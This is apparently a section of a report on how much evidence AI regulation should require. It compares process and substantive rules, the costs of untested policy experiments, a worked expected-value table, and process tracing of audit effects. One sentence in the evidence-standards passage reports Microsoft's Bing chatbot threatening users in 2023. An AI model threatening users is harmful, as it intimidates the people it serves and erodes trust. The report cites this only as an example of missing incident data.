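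To validate completed risk reports as a proxy for fewer incidents, researchers would need several interventions that improved the reports by different amounts, along with incident counts for each. This is circular for the rarest harms, because researchers turned to a proxy for lack of incidents to count. They could validate the reports against smaller, more common incidents, such as data leaks and near misses, but this assumes that small and large accidents have similar causes. Dangerous faults found by outside testers are a better proxy than completed reports, because fewer things have to go right between fixing a fault and preventing an accident.

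### The dispute over evidence standards

Fields differ on what counts as credible evidence, and AI policy has no settled standard. In health policy, credible evidence usually means randomised trials or observational data, while economic policy also relies on theoretical forecasts.

In a 2024 article that Casper and colleagues criticise, Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued that evidence of a risk should meet a high standard before governments make major policy commitments. In 2025, Bommasani and a larger group proposed that, in the meantime, governments encourage testing before release, require companies to publish more about their safety practices, monitor harms after release and protect independent researchers from legal threats.

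Casper and colleagues object that requiring strong evidence before acting favours whoever holds the evidence. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also harder to study than others, and a harm that has never happened leaves no data. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies exploited such gaps for decades by calling for more research.

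Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which limit how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement for nutrition labels is a process rule. They accept that poor evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but consider it a reason to adopt process rules sooner, since these produce information. They list 15 such measures, including registration of models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

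The two groups therefore disagree less than they seem to. One remaining difference concerns marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond what people can already do with tools such as search engines. Bommasani's group wants policy to focus on it, while Casper and colleagues point out that forecasts of marginal risk will always be partly speculative. Strictly requiring proof of marginal risk could indefinitely postpone a rule on a harm that has not yet happened.

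Casper and colleagues are too confident that process rules have few drawbacks. They call the downside of requiring some companies to register their models "practically negligible", which is reasonable if registering only means filling in a short form. But New York's hiring law is also a process rule, and it led some employers to stop using automated tools while producing few published audits.

A process can become a substitute for evidence. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) examines the rules and guidelines of New York's courts, which repeatedly call for error rates and independent tests that do not exist for legal AI. Without them, legal institutions fall back on training, checklists and duties to review the AI's work. Reviews produce useful evidence only if somebody records the mistakes reviewers find.

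Public comments on proposed US rules provide a partial test of the claim that industry dominates the evidence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 comments on 40 proposals and requests for information. In comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence than others, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and legal sources. This counts against the idea that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material through public comments. It is still consistent with Casper and colleagues' main complaint, because a company that withholds its most important data would also cite less evidence.

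Requiring companies to produce more evidence now has broad support. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which summarises points of agreement among AI researchers, states that reporting by frontier developers would greatly help research on AI risks.

### The cost of rules nobody measures

The opposing worry is that governments adopt rules without good evidence, never find out whether they work, and keep them anyway. *Toward a Culture of Persistent Regulatory Experimentation and Evaluation* (Greenstone, 2009) is a classic statement of this worry. The US government typically estimates a rule's costs and benefits only before the rule takes effect, when it knows least. The available estimates of cost per life saved range from $100,000 for some safety rules to $100 billion for a rule on waste disposal. Greenstone doubts these figures because they are also forecasts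 made before the rules took effect.

Measurement can also help defend a good rule against mistaken predictions. When the US began to require catalytic converters in cars, opponents commonly claimed that each would cost up to $300, and carmakers predicted that fuel economy would fall by as much as 20%. The actual cost was about $165, and the first model with the required converter had 13.5% better fuel economy than its predecessor.

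Greenstone compares regulation unfavourably with medicine, where a new drug has to pass trials before doctors can prescribe it. The comparison is weaker for safety rules, because requiring the same evidence for a rule would leave an untested product on the market while researchers tested the rule. Greenstone's practical proposals are easier to accept. They call for governments to introduce rules on a small scale where possible, let states try different versions, pay independent researchers to evaluate the rules and publish the data.

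Scott Wallsten, an economist who has advocated policy experiments, is now more sceptical of them. In the Technology Policy Institute's *Why Policy Experiments Never End* (2026), he argues that a new programme creates groups with a stake in it before it produces evidence, as companies invest, consultants sell compliance services, and officials develop routines. His main example is a US scheme for sharing radio frequencies, which regulators introduced as an experiment. More than a decade later, experts on different sides still could not agree on how to measure its success.

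Some experiments do end. Texas closed a health care programme in December 2025 after arranging other coverage for its members, and the US patent office let a pilot expire in 2024 after repeatedly extending it since 2013. Wallsten recommends deciding in advance what result would end a programme, how it would end and which side has to prove its case, but doubts that politicians can be held to such promises. An article in Lawfare still argues for experiments, on the grounds that rules that seem permanent raise the stakes and make compromise harder. Both arguments are plausible, since a provisional rule may be easier to pass but still hard to repeal.

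### Comparing the cost of waiting with the cost of a wrong rule

A simple calculation shows when each side is right. Suppose a rule has a 50% chance of working and costs companies $4 million a year whether or not it works. The government is planning for ten years, and a two-year study that always gives the correct answer costs $1 million. The table shows each choice's expected net benefit, in millions of dollars, for a rule that would prevent $10 million of harm a year if it works and for one that would prevent $40 million.

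| Choice | Prevents $10 million a year | Prevents $40 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Never adopt the rule | 0 | 0 |
| Adopt it for everyone, permanently | 10 | 160 |
| Test it in a very small pilot, then adopt it if it works | 23 | 143 |
| Apply it to a random half of companies for two years, then extend or repeal it | 24 | 159 |
| The same, but repeal proves politically impossible | 16 | 151 |

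For the pilot, the calculation is 0.5 × 8 × (10 − 4) − 1 = 23, since the government adopts the rule half the time and then benefits for eight years. Waiting for the pilot is much better than adopting the rule without its evidence when the harm is modest, but worse when the harm is four times as large.

Whether the government can repeal a failed rule matters most for the smaller harm. Starting with half of the companies is slightly better than the pilot if repeal is possible, but the pilot is clearly better if it is not, which supports Wallsten's caution. For the larger harm, starting with half is better than the pilot even if the government cannot repeal the rule. Although a government can repeal an unnecessary reporting rule, the harm itself may be irreversible, because the government cannot take back a model that criminals have already copied.

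A study is valuable only if it could change the decision. The smaller rule is worth adopting if its chance of working exceeds 4/10, or 40%, and the larger one if it exceeds 4/40, or 10%. Suppose a realistic, imperfect study would move the estimate from 50% to either 30% or 70%. A result of 30% would stop the government from adopting the smaller rule. Both results exceed 10%, so studying the larger rule would waste money. Even for the smaller rule, the expected value of waiting two years for the study is $11 million, only slightly more than the $10 million from adopting the rule at once.

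*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) similarly recommends that the evidence required to assess an AI system depend on how severe and reversible an error would be and on the available alternatives. When several possibilities remain credible, it advises assessors to ask whether the same action is justified under each. By this standard, a trial with 12 frontier developers would be a poor reason to delay a rule, because almost no result could show whether the rule prevents rare disasters.

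The probabilities are the weak point of any such calculation. Someone who gives the larger rule a 5% chance of working would reject it, while someone who expects a catastrophe would adopt almost any rule. Writing the numbers down at least makes it clear which disagreements affect the decision.

### Evidence without a comparison group

When no comparison group exists, evaluators can still examine how an intervention might have produced an outcome in a particular case. Two common methods are process tracing and contribution analysis.

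Process tracing tests rival explanations against detailed evidence, such as dated documents and interviews. Some evidence can rule an explanation out. If IBM began rebuilding its face recognition software months before it received the Gender Shades results, as the company stated, those results cannot have started the project. Other evidence makes an explanation more likely without being essential to it. Microsoft, for example, linked to Gender Shades when it announced its improved software. The strength of such evidence depends on how much more likely it is under one explanation than under the other:

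new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the audit influenced the company / probability if it did not).

Suppose an evaluator initially gives even odds that the audit influenced Microsoft. If an influenced company would publish such a link 60% of the time and an uninfluenced one 10% of the time, seeing the link raises the odds to 6 to 1, or about 86%. An internal email ordering the work because of the audit would be stronger evidence, but outsiders seldom see one.

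Contribution analysis starts from a theory of change. The evaluator collects evidence for each step, looks for other explanations and then gathers more evidence wherever the case is weakest. For a rule that requires risk reports, the evaluator could check whether managers read the reports, whether they delayed any releases as a result, and whether a plaintiff or an important customer had already demanded the same delay. If the evidence holds up, the evaluator can conclude that the rule contributed to the delay.

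Both methods work with a single company, so they suit studies of frontier developers and individual accidents. They rarely show how large an effect was. An evaluator may establish that a report led a company to fix a fault without knowing whether the company would have found it a week later anyway. Long causal chains also weaken the conclusion. If five steps each have an independent 80% chance of being right, the whole explanation has a 33% chance. People who already know the outcome can easily construct a convincing story, so evaluators should write down in advance what evidence would count against it.

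Doctors had a plausible mechanism for the heart drugs and good evidence that they suppressed extra heartbeats, yet the drugs killed people. Many philosophers of medicine take this to show that statistical evidence is better than reasoning about mechanisms. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* (2021) discusses a different interpretation by Holman, who blames the drug industry's financial influence on the research and concludes that the case does not settle which kind of evidence is better. An evaluator tracing a safeguard's effects inside an AI company faces both dangers, since the mechanism may be wrong and the company usually chooses which documents to share.
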